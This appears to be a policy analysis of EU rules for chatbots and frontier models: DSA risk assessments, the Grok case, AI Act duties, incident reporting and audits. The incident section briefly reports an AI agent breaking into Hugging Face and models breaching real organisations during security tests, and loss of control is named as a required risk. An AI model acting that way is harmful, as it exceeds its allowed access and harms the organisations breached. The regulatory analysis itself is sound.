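The European Board for Digital Services (2026) points to Recital 90 of the DSA, under which providers should use the best available evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most at risk. For example, the provider of a chatbot popular with teenagers would need to talk to some of them.

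OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when its extra duties begin, and it must repeat the assessment every year. The public may have to wait to read it, since the first designated services had to comply by late August 2023 but their reports only came out in late 2024.

### Before a risky launch

A provider must also do a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks it has identified. It must send a report of that assessment to the Commission and its national regulator.

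The term "critical impact" is open to interpretation. A memory feature that carries personal details between conversations would probably qualify, as would a voice that imitates a close friend, but a new font would not. Replacing the model is harder to classify because the product looks the same to users, but a slightly more flattering model changes the answers in millions of conversations. A sensible provider would run its existing safety tests on every new model and write a full assessment if the results were clearly worse or the model could do something new.

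Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation. If the ads start before January 2027, OpenAI would not have to assess their risks before launch, but it will have to cover them in its first yearly risk assessment and keep a public archive of them.

### How much mitigation is enough?

Mitigation measures under Article 35 must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The article lists options, including changes to design, moderation, recommender systems and advertising, measures to protect children, and labels on synthetic media. A provider can choose other measures, but it must consider their effect on fundamental rights, since removing too much lawful speech is also a risk.

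The Commission's cases show some of what this standard requires. In May 2026 it fined the online shop Temu because its assessment relied on general information about the sector instead of evidence from its own platform. In November it reached preliminary findings that Temu's mitigation was also inadequate. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu asked sellers for safety test reports on very few products and often did not check the ones it received. It had not increased inspections or human moderators in proportion to its listings. It also punished only individual stores, so a trader with several could keep selling through the others.

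A chatbot provider could make the same mistakes. It might cite published research on teenagers and AI but no data from its own service, keep the same number of safety staff while its audience triples, or ban an abusive user but fail to stop them from returning the next day with a new account.

In December 2026 the Commission made preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026), Meta had named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four yearly reports, yet the risk stayed largely the same. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* adds that the Commission faulted how Meta had judged the likelihood and severity of the harm.

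Meta rejects the findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That figure doesn't include the scam ads Meta missed, and the Commission says scam ads had billions of impressions in the EU. Similarly, if a chatbot provider counted only the harmful requests it refused, its count would leave out the ones it answered.

### An example: minors who rely on a chatbot emotionally

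Suppose a 14-year-old uses a chatbot for homework and one evening tells it about being lonely. The chatbot answers immediately, at any hour, and rarely disagrees. The teenager starts to confide in it instead of friends, and because it remembers earlier conversations, each new one feels more personal. The teenager may lose sleep and withdraw from other people. In the worst case, the chatbot misses signs of suicidal thoughts or goes along with them.

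Some teenagers may find such conversations helpful, so an assessment has to distinguish harmful reliance from ordinary use. In an invented example, 3 million minors in the EU use the chatbot, 2% of them (60,000) rely on it heavily, and one in 100 of those (600) comes to serious harm within a year. The risk rating then depends a lot on how the provider frames the likelihood. Serious harm sounds very unlikely for any one minor, at 1 in 5,000, but is almost certain to happen to someone on the service.

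Article 34 covers the effects of a whole service, so the provider should rate likelihood across all its users. Severity is also high, because the victims are children and some of the harm is irreversible. The provider should therefore start with a high rating and lower it only for safeguards it can show are effective.

| How the harm develops | Possible measure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
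| A minor uses the chatbot as an adult | Age estimation, with a way to correct errors | Share of minors it recognises in tests, and share of adults it wrongly restricts |
| The chatbot encourages attachment | Training the model not to claim feelings for the user or beg them to stay | Rate of such replies in long test conversations, in every EU language |
| Use becomes compulsive | Break reminders, no notifications at night, fewer suggested follow-up questions | Change in very heavy use, compared with users who do not have the measure yet |
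| A minor is in crisis | Recognising warning signs, ending any role-play and offering a local helpline | Share of crises missed in tests that clinicians have written |

To test break reminders, the provider could first introduce them for half of its younger users. Suppose 2% of both groups are heavy users at the start, and after eight weeks the share is 1.5% with reminders and 1.9% without. The reminders then account for a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 12,000 of the 3 million minors. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed 0.5 points to them.

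Less use does not prove that anyone is better off. Some teenagers may have moved to another chatbot or claimed to be adults. The provider would also need to ask users in both groups about sleep, loneliness and contact with friends.

Most of these measures have drawbacks. Age checks also collect data about adults. An automatic alert to parents could endanger a child who has been describing abuse at home. Refusing to discuss feelings at all would be simple, but it could turn away a child who has nobody else to talk to. Continuing the conversation while directing the child to human help seems more proportionate.

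Articles 34 and 35 matter more for protecting minors on ChatGPT than on a social network, because Article 28 of the DSA, which separately requires online platforms to protect minors, does not apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine. The Commission issued its 2025 guidelines on minors under Article 28, so they do not directly bind ChatGPT either, but they will probably influence its risk assessment. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection with the guidelines. They list Bing, another designated search engine, among these companies.

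The Commission also regards compulsive use as a systemic risk. In 2026 it made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. In November it added a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

### Must OpenAI assess the chat function?

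A lonely teenager's conversations may never trigger a web search, so this example depends on whether the chat function counts as a "related system" of the search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it may, and add that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Before the designation, Kaun expected search-engine status to cover only the part of a chatbot that searches the internet.

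WhatsApp's designation, which is for its Channels feature, seems to support the narrow reading. PPC Land describes WhatsApp's encrypted groups as outside the framework. If sharing an app were enough to make two systems related, Article 34 would seem to cover private messaging too.

But ChatGPT's search cannot work without the model that interprets the question and writes the answer, whereas WhatsApp's Channels could work without private messages. Users can also switch between chatting and searching within a single ChatGPT conversation. The chat function is therefore a much stronger candidate for a related system than WhatsApp's private messages are. Related systems still need a limit, and a separate OpenAI video app with its own users would probably fall outside it.

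Vermeulen and Lemoine's fallback is to examine the model only for its effect on search. This would help less with emotional reliance, because OpenAI might test what happens when a teenager searches for ways to self-harm but ignore what happens over six months of nightly conversation with the model.

Kaun would amend the DSA to create a category for chatbots, with its own duties on minors and manipulative design. That would be clearer than stretching the definition of a search engine to cover them, but it needs new legislation. Until then, OpenAI would take a considerable risk by leaving the chat function out of its risk assessment, because the Commission is already investigating X over how it assessed its own chatbot.

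### Grok

X began building Grok into its platform in 2024 and made it free for all users that December, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. In September 2025 the Commission asked X for information about Grok, including antisemitic content it had produced that summer. X therefore knew the Commission was concerned about Grok at least three months before users began using it on photographs of real people.

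Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to a figure Vergnolle cites from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. X's risk reports left Grok out and treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item" because, it said, its controls were managing it. Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

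The European Commission opened its investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, saying that the risks "seem to have materialised". According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the main issues are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special assessment before deploying features with a critical impact. The Commission also widened an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok.

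The Commission may find it easier to prove that X failed to submit a special assessment than that its safeguards were inadequate. For the missing assessment, it would have to show that Grok's features were likely to have a critical impact, and then only that X did not send a report in time. The adequacy of X's safeguards is a much more open question.

As of 6 November 2026, the European Commission's register listed no further step on Grok. Its only later entry for X, from July, records that the Commission accepted an action plan and does not mention the chatbot. Vergnolle was still awaiting an outcome on 3 December. The three DSA cases that have ended in fines took 19 to 28 months from the opening of proceedings. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. The Commission can impose interim measures, but the register lists none.

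Other regulators are also investigating X. The UK's Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026, and by October it was deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cites Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. Molloy (2026), in *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, reports that Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán began a separate investigation into X's age checks in September.

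The AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The ban makes it easier to act against a tool too small for designation, but it does not replace a decision on X.

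### What services reported in 2026

Most designated services described AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk reports. Scott and Jahangir found that in 2026 the services discussed generative AI in connection with every kind of harm. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Its report is therefore the closest precedent for the lonely teenager example.

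X's 2026 report discusses generative AI, though Vergnolle's count of three reports does not seem to include it. X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly presented this as a problem with images made elsewhere. The Grok scandal makes that hard to accept as a full account of the risk. AliExpress, another online shop, wrote that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it is unclear what share of all its AI-generated videos that was.

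Several companies, including TikTok, Bing and Meta, also changed how they score risks. Meta merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram and cut their length by 45%. The Commission drew on a comparison of four years of Meta's reports in its case over scam ads. That comparison would have been harder if the scoring scale had changed every year.

The Board's second report, published on 1 July 2026, draws on the assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, which did not yet include ChatGPT. The Board found that risks to minors, including grooming, harmful content and addictive design, were among the most prominent and recurrent. It noted that AI-made sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some services, and recorded concerns about how chatbots affect minors' mental well-being.

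The report is less useful on how to reduce risks. Article 35(2) requires the Board to identify best practices, but for the second year running it described what companies do without endorsing any of it. It also warned readers not to treat the report as guidance on compliance. OpenAI can therefore learn from the report what Google or TikTok has tried, but not whether the Board considers it good enough.

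### Companies that assess themselves

Kaun's objection to proposed changes to the AI Act, that they would let companies "grade their own homework", also applies to Article 34. The provider decides which risks to examine, holds most of the data and chooses the rating scale. It may also earn more when people spend longer on the service, which gives it a reason to underrate compulsive use. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud as "very low" in 2026, while its auditor found that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

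A company's own assessment is only the first check. An outside firm must audit its compliance every year, though many auditors in 2026 declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating. Approved researchers can request internal data about systemic risks under Article 40(4), and Article 40(12) gives a wider group access to data that is already public. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

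These checks work better for a shop than for a chatbot. Anyone can order a toy from Temu and test it. Researchers can open a ChatGPT account and pretend to be 14, but they cannot see how real teenagers talk to it, and few of those conversations are public. Access to internal data is more important for chatbots, but also more sensitive because the conversations are private. Without it, outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had underestimated the risk of emotional reliance.

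### Penalties so far

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. The Commission can also impose periodic payments until the company complies, or accept binding commitments instead of a fine.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Deceptive verification badges, poor advertising archive, blocked access for researchers |
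| Temu | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Failures in assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products |

These fines total €870 million. The US government has announced it will join the court challenge to X's fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but had fined only these three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call it too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. That week it closed another case against Meta after the company promised to make illegal content easier to report.

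In the AliExpress case, the Commission reduced the company's responsibility somewhat because the law was new. OpenAI could argue something similar in a first case against a standalone chatbot. The argument would be less convincing for a basic failure, such as an assessment with no evidence from ChatGPT itself, because the Commission has already fined Temu for that kind of failure.

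## What must the developer of a designated model do?

OpenAI's DSA duties apply to ChatGPT as a service. It has separate duties for the models behind ChatGPT under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use;
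- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and attack.

The developer must also meet the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every general-purpose model. All these rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

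Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Nine independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the chapter's drafting. A developer can follow the code or show in some other way that it complies with the act. Following the code is evidence of compliance but not conclusive proof.

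Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published at the end of July. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU, and it must convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

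### From a written framework to a release decision

A developer that follows the code goes through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. The framework must be final within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks and describes how each could lead to harm.
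3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.
5. It gives the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, with the test results and its reasons for going ahead.
6. It monitors the model in use. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed, and reviews the framework every year.

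Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They may have to give it tools or more computing power per answer, and they must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse it. Testing with more computing power partly makes up for a weakness of the compute threshold, which ignores the computing power a model uses when it answers.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

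The developer's security duty includes protecting the model against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from this duty if it is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The developer chooses its own tiers, so the process has the same weakness as self-assessment under the DSA. The code requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the developer has to describe a more dangerous model before building one. But the developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the office can accept the full report 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version.

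### Harmful manipulation and elections

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Harmful manipulation is the risk most closely related to elections. The code defines it as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers, and says it could undermine democratic processes.

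In an invented example, a developer asks volunteers to discuss a referendum with its model and compares them with volunteers who discussed something else. It sets three tiers for the shift in support: less than 2 percentage points, 2 to 5 points, and anything larger, which it considers unacceptable without more safeguards. The model shifts support by 4.2 points. The code requires a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements. The developer has set this at 1 point, so it must treat the result as 5.2 points, which puts the model in the top tier. The developer could train the model to refuse to write personalised political messages, then test whether users can get around the refusal.

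A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date fits this category poorly, because nobody intends to distort anything. The code does list a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, as a possible source of risk, and democratic processes as a subject to consider. But a developer could still conclude that the risk is not systemic under the AI Act because weaker models make the same mistake. For ChatGPT, the DSA is the better tool for addressing such errors.

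### Twelve frameworks compared

Many developers had published safety frameworks before the code existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

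| Area | Median | Best single company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the framework that scored best on it. That score is 54%, three times the median.

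All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk. Several measured their risks relative to their competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry. Only Google DeepMind covered all four risk areas that the study looked for, including harmful manipulation. Most of the others did not explain their omissions. A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must now cover manipulation.

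These scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them. The scores also measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good that process is, so a company could score well by setting a clear danger threshold that is far too high.

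Stelling and colleagues disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The rankings depend heavily on the method. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The gap between the median and the best combined practice is more informative than the ranking, because each practice in the last column already appears in some company's framework.

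### When must a developer report an incident?

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The *Code of Practice* adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

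| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

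The five-day deadline seems to apply to two cases from July 2026. An agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer met its deadline.

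Election interference has no reporting deadline of its own. The nearest category is a breach of fundamental-rights duties, which allows 15 days. If a developer learned ten days before a vote that its model was giving false voting instructions, it could report the problem five days after the vote and still be on time.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a way to decide which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

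1. whether AI helped to cause the incident;
2. whether the incident is of a kind that the rules exclude, such as military use;
3. whether it involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, a stolen model or loss of control, which calls for escalation before anyone is harmed;
4. whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together;
5. what kind of harm it did, and how severe the harm was;
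6. whether it could spread across borders;
7. whether it did permanent damage that affects other countries;
8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

They tested this on ten incidents. Five called for escalation, two for an alert, and three for no international response. The fourth criterion was decisive for the sexualised images that users made with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Any one image might rate as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. Two cases of Russian influence operations also called for escalation.

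The test is small, and other assessors might judge the same incidents differently. The severity scale also needs work. The paper reports that the Grok case passed the severity test as a group of incidents but did not reach the required level in any single category of harm.

Gomez and colleagues' criticism of existing law is more persuasive. They find that the AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly respond to confirmed harm and treat incidents one at a time. The code's five-day rule partly fixes the first problem, because a developer must report a stolen model even if nobody has misused it yet. The second problem remains, and it matters for chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. In these cases there is no single event to report, and the harm has no clear beginning or end.

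Their solution comes from finance, where firms track losses from fraud and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose a chatbot answers 2 million questions about voting in a week and normally gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 10,000. With a tolerance of 1%, an update that raised the error rate to 2% would trigger a report, even if no single user suffered serious harm. Regulators would first have to agree on what counts as an error, and developers would have to measure the error rate continuously.

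### When the model is part of a designated service

Because OpenAI is responsible for both ChatGPT and its models, some of its work could count under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). DSA risk management can satisfy the AI Act's "corresponding" duties for an embedded model, under the presumption in Recital 118 of the AI Act.

The word "corresponding" limits how much work this saves. A study of how ChatGPT persuades voters could support both its yearly DSA assessment and the model report. But Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA contain no close equivalent to the incident deadlines or the duty to protect a model from theft. A yearly assessment of ChatGPT also comes too late to replace tests before a new model's release. OpenAI would be unwise to rely on the presumption beyond the duties that overlap.

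Hacker and colleagues call for stronger coordination between the two regimes. They describe Grok's images on X as a nearly perfect example of harm from combining a model with a platform. The model made the images easy to produce and the platform spread them, so assessing either one alone could underestimate the risk.

The AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave more of the supervision to the AI Office. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises two kinds of AI systems: those whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and those built into a designated service. This has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy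 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

ChatGPT falls into both groups. The change matters more for a designated online shop that builds an assistant on another company's model. The AI Office, instead of a national authority, now checks whether the assistant tells users that it is an AI system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts, and some other high-risk systems.

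The omnibus did not merge the two laws, which still have different procedures and different maximum fines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the model duties, the Commission could not penalise developers that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million, half the maximum under the DSA.

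The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, says developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for details of how they comply with EU copyright rules. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself.

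Outsiders have limited ways to alert the AI Office to a breach of Article 55. The office's public complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties, according to Help Net Security. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but voters and election monitors have no dedicated channel.

Opinions differ on how tough the Commission will be. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects it to issue more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and wanted the Commission to act before a major incident. Enforcement also depends heavily on staffing, and in 2025 the experts who led the drafting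 of the safety chapter backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

### Duties in US state laws

California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, but they must publish it. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees the full framework, and the public gets a summary only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Californian framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally.

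A developer in California can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a statement that a company "may consider" pausing development at a certain risk level is much harder to break than a promise to pause.

California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, requires developers to publish a framework, but it usually gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

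The Californian law concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped to swing an election through false stories, that would not meet the definition if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In the EU, a developer that has signed the Safety and Security chapter must at least assess the risk of such election interference before releasing the model.

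## What does an independent audit check, and can a generative system be audited?

Under Article 37 of the DSA, an auditor checks each designated service every year against all its duties in the act's chapter on due diligence, from the complaints system to the risk assessment, and against any voluntary codes the company has signed. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expected the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which bears on elections, to be audited for the first time in the 2025–2026 round.

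### Who audits, and with what access

The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) contains the detailed rules. The auditor can be one firm or a group of firms with subcontractors. Each must be independent of the company, but they can pool their expertise. An audit of a chatbot might need one firm that understands language models and another that understands fundamental rights.

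Before hiring an auditor, the company must check it for conflicts of interest. A firm that has advised the company on DSA compliance, or tested its moderation tools for internal purposes, has a conflict. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts can still do the DSA audit.

The company must first describe its internal controls and hand over the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to data (including personal data), documents, staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. It must not influence the choice of tests or samples. For each duty, the auditor:

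1. estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, given the nature of the service and the quality of the company's controls;
2. tests whether those controls work;
3. analyses records and data to see whether the company complied;
4. tests the service itself if there are reasonable doubts, or if the auditor thinks such tests are necessary.

An auditor can therefore approve some duties based mainly on documents and controls. A recital says that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, but the binding article leaves more discretion.

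The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level, without giving a percentage. The conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that receives "positive with comments" on a duty has still complied with it. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

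Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, under Article 37(4) as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The company replies in an implementation report, which sets out what it will do and when. When an auditor commented that nobody had yet used X's process for out-of-court disputes, X (2025) answered just "not applicable" because the auditor had recommended no measures.

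The first audit period starts on the day the extra duties begin, and the auditor must finish within a year of that day. The company publishes the report three months after the audit is complete, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. If ChatGPT's duties begin in January 2027, its first audit is due by January 2028, and the public may not see the report until April 2028. Each later audit period starts where the previous one ended.

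### What auditors have found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) has the most complete count. KPMG is TikTok's auditor, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

| Audit round | Services | Negative overall | Other results | Negative conclusions on single duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 | 3, none of them fully positive | 11% |
| 2025 | 23 | 19 | 1 positive, 1 positive with comments, 2 without an overall opinion | 6% |

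The overall opinion is a weak measure of how well a service is doing. Suppose an auditor checks 80 duties and each has an independent 2% chance of a negative conclusion. The service would still have about an 80% chance of at least one negative conclusion, and therefore of a negative overall opinion. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and the share that were positive rose from 72% to 79%. Some auditors add finer grades. The 2025 audit of Google Play, for example, uses "negative – except for" to mark partial compliance (Google, 2025).

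Auditors found most fault with routine procedures. In 2025, 43% of conclusions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what a service had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. The figure was 5% for the main duty to assess systemic risks and 9% for the duty to reduce them. These low figures are weak evidence that companies manage systemic risks well, because a late notification is easy to prove, whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether a risk assessment was good enough. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on the two risk duties to the broad and subjective wording of those duties. Auditors reached no conclusion on them in about one case in six.

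Many of these gaps are due to open investigations, which auditors have handled inconsistently. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single duty in 2025 but gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's open cases. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion.

Some services had not published their 2026 reports by the start of December, so a full count for the third round is not yet possible. According to Scott and Jahangir, KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency and its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left out seven areas of risk for the online shop Shein. Both firms cited open investigations, and Deloitte said it could not obtain confidential information that the Commission held.

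Auditors who leave out areas under open investigation give the public the least help on the questions most in doubt. The Commission may have better evidence in its files, but the auditor has its own right to the company's data and can run its own tests. An open investigation also seems like a warning sign that should lead to more testing.

Outside tests have also produced less favourable results than the audits. In 2025, auditors gave 80% of services a fully positive conclusion on the basic duty to keep a public advertising archive. In June 2026, the German consumer federation vzbv examined the archives of AliExpress, Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Zalando. None fully complied with the law, according to etailment's *DSA-Werbearchive* (2026). Searches worked poorly or not at all, and some entries were incomplete or wrong. The audits and the vzbv study covered different dates and services,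 and vzbv applied its own reading of the law, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, vzbv tried to use the archives as a member of the public would, which is a good test of whether they serve their purpose.

### Pornhub and its auditor

In 2026 FTI Consulting found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of every visitor. It argued that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning.

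Article 28 requires a platform to protect minors "on their service", so Pornhub's first argument, that some teenagers would go elsewhere, is a poor reason for letting them in even if it is true. The privacy argument is stronger, because the law requires proportionate measures and some age checks collect a lot of data. But it is a better reason for choosing a check that collects less data than for having no check.

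The Commission took a view close to FTI's in March 2026. It preliminarily found that Pornhub and three other pornography sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough and had given more weight to commercial concerns than to social ones (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). FTI judged the matter while that investigation was open, which weakens the claim that auditors have to stay silent.

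Stripchat, one of the other three sites, had received the only fully positive audit of 2025 a few months earlier. If the Commission's preliminary findings are confirmed, one auditor was right about Pornhub and another missed a serious failure at Stripchat.

FTI's first negative finding did not change Pornhub's policy. An auditor can only recommend measures, and a fine or an order has to come from the Commission after its own investigation.

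### Is an auditor independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor that depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* describes the auditors as "nominally shielded" from interference, but found the first audits more useful on average than the companies' own assessments.

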